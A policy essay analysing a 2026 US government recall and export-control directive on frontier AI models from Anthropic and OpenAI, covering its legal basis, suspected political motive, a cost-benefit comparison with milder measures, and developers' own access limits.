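Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls the recall arbitrary. No formal test or agreed threshold preceded it, and it came after customers had begun to rely on the model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, similarly complained of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

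The legal powers cited in the letter were poorly suited to the restrictions. One was a 2018 power to control emerging technologies, which the department had never used before, according to an expert cited by the Miami Herald. The other was a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported capabilities give that concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

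An export rule also restricts users by nationality, which poorly predicts who will misuse a model. As written, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. An American customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeds the government's authority.

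Private letters avoid scrutiny that a new rule would face. Kessler said this one did not go through interagency review and did not need to. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers, but had never sent one this broad.

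Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers" for a model, TechCentral reported. When officials approve 20 companies, they also make those companies' competitors wait. Under a published standard for security and legitimate need, any organisation that met the standard could qualify.

Many people also suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of it and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) describes the legal fight that followed. Remarks in June about the company's attitude added to this suspicion. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on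 latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness".

The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a purely political motive, because OpenAI had no such feud. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI got a 13-day preview while Anthropic got a recall. That difference may have arisen because OpenAI agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic had already released its model and declined to pull it. If the same threshold had applied to both companies, the motive would have mattered much less, since anyone could have checked whether each model was above it.

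### The best defence

The government's defenders can say, with some justification, that the capability was new, that officials had little time, and that the measure was short and easy to reverse. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it warned that the fallout from such capabilities could be severe, and Albergotti argues that the company must take some responsibility if the government overreacted to its warnings. If Fable 5 had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, even a few days of access could have done lasting harm, because attackers can still use the flaws they have found after a model goes offline. The recall ended within three weeks.

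The government was partly responsible for the shortage of time. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they did not object. Officials could have agreed with Anthropic in advance on what kind of bypass would justify a pause. But the executive order's process for testing models was not due for another two months, and Amazon's report was new information.

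A short, reversible measure still has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that losing the model for 19 days costs users $156 million, and that a serious hole in its safeguards would let attackers do $2 billion of damage in that time. Suppose also that Anthropic could keep the model available but send all security and code-review requests to Opus 4.8, much as it already did with biology questions. Rerouting them might remove 80 percent of the risk and 40 percent of the benefit.

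| Chance of a serious hole | Net gain from the recall | Net gain from the milder measure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent (after a minor bypass) | −$16 million | $50 million |
| 72 percent (after a bypass that yields a unique attack) | $1.28 billion | $1.09 billion |

The recall is a better choice than the milder measure only with the stronger evidence. Officials who feared the worst on 12 June could reasonably have demanded the milder measure immediately and tested Amazon's technique on harder tasks over the weekend. Anthropic could also have offered that measure itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the recall would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

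The restriction on GPT-5.6 is the easiest to defend. The government made its request before anyone depended on the model, and OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Under the assumptions behind the $156 million figure, the 13-day restriction cost about $107 million, or less if OpenAI would have spent some of that time testing anyway. That is a modest price for checking a new capability, but officials never published the results.

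### Limits that developers set themselves

In the autumn, two developers restricted models on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities and released a more restricted version widely. On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

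OpenAI's approach gives up less benefit than a recall, because people can use the model for everything except the most dangerous work. It also had a named threshold, which the government's actions in June lacked, but OpenAI set that threshold itself. The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model was below the Critical level, so officials were either using a lower threshold or measuring something else. OpenAI's limits were perhaps not entirely voluntary, since Kessler had told Congress in July what BIS could do to companies that did not cooperate.

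A government threshold would apply even to developers that would rather release their models, so a less careful American rival could not undo the effect of OpenAI's restraint. It would also make companies' decisions comparable. At present, one company could withhold a model that another would consider safe enough to sell, and outsiders could not tell whether the models or the companies' standards differed.

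Developers also have no duty to weigh everyone's gains and losses. A public rule could require officials to do so, to confirm the developer's test results independently, and to say when a temporary restriction will end.
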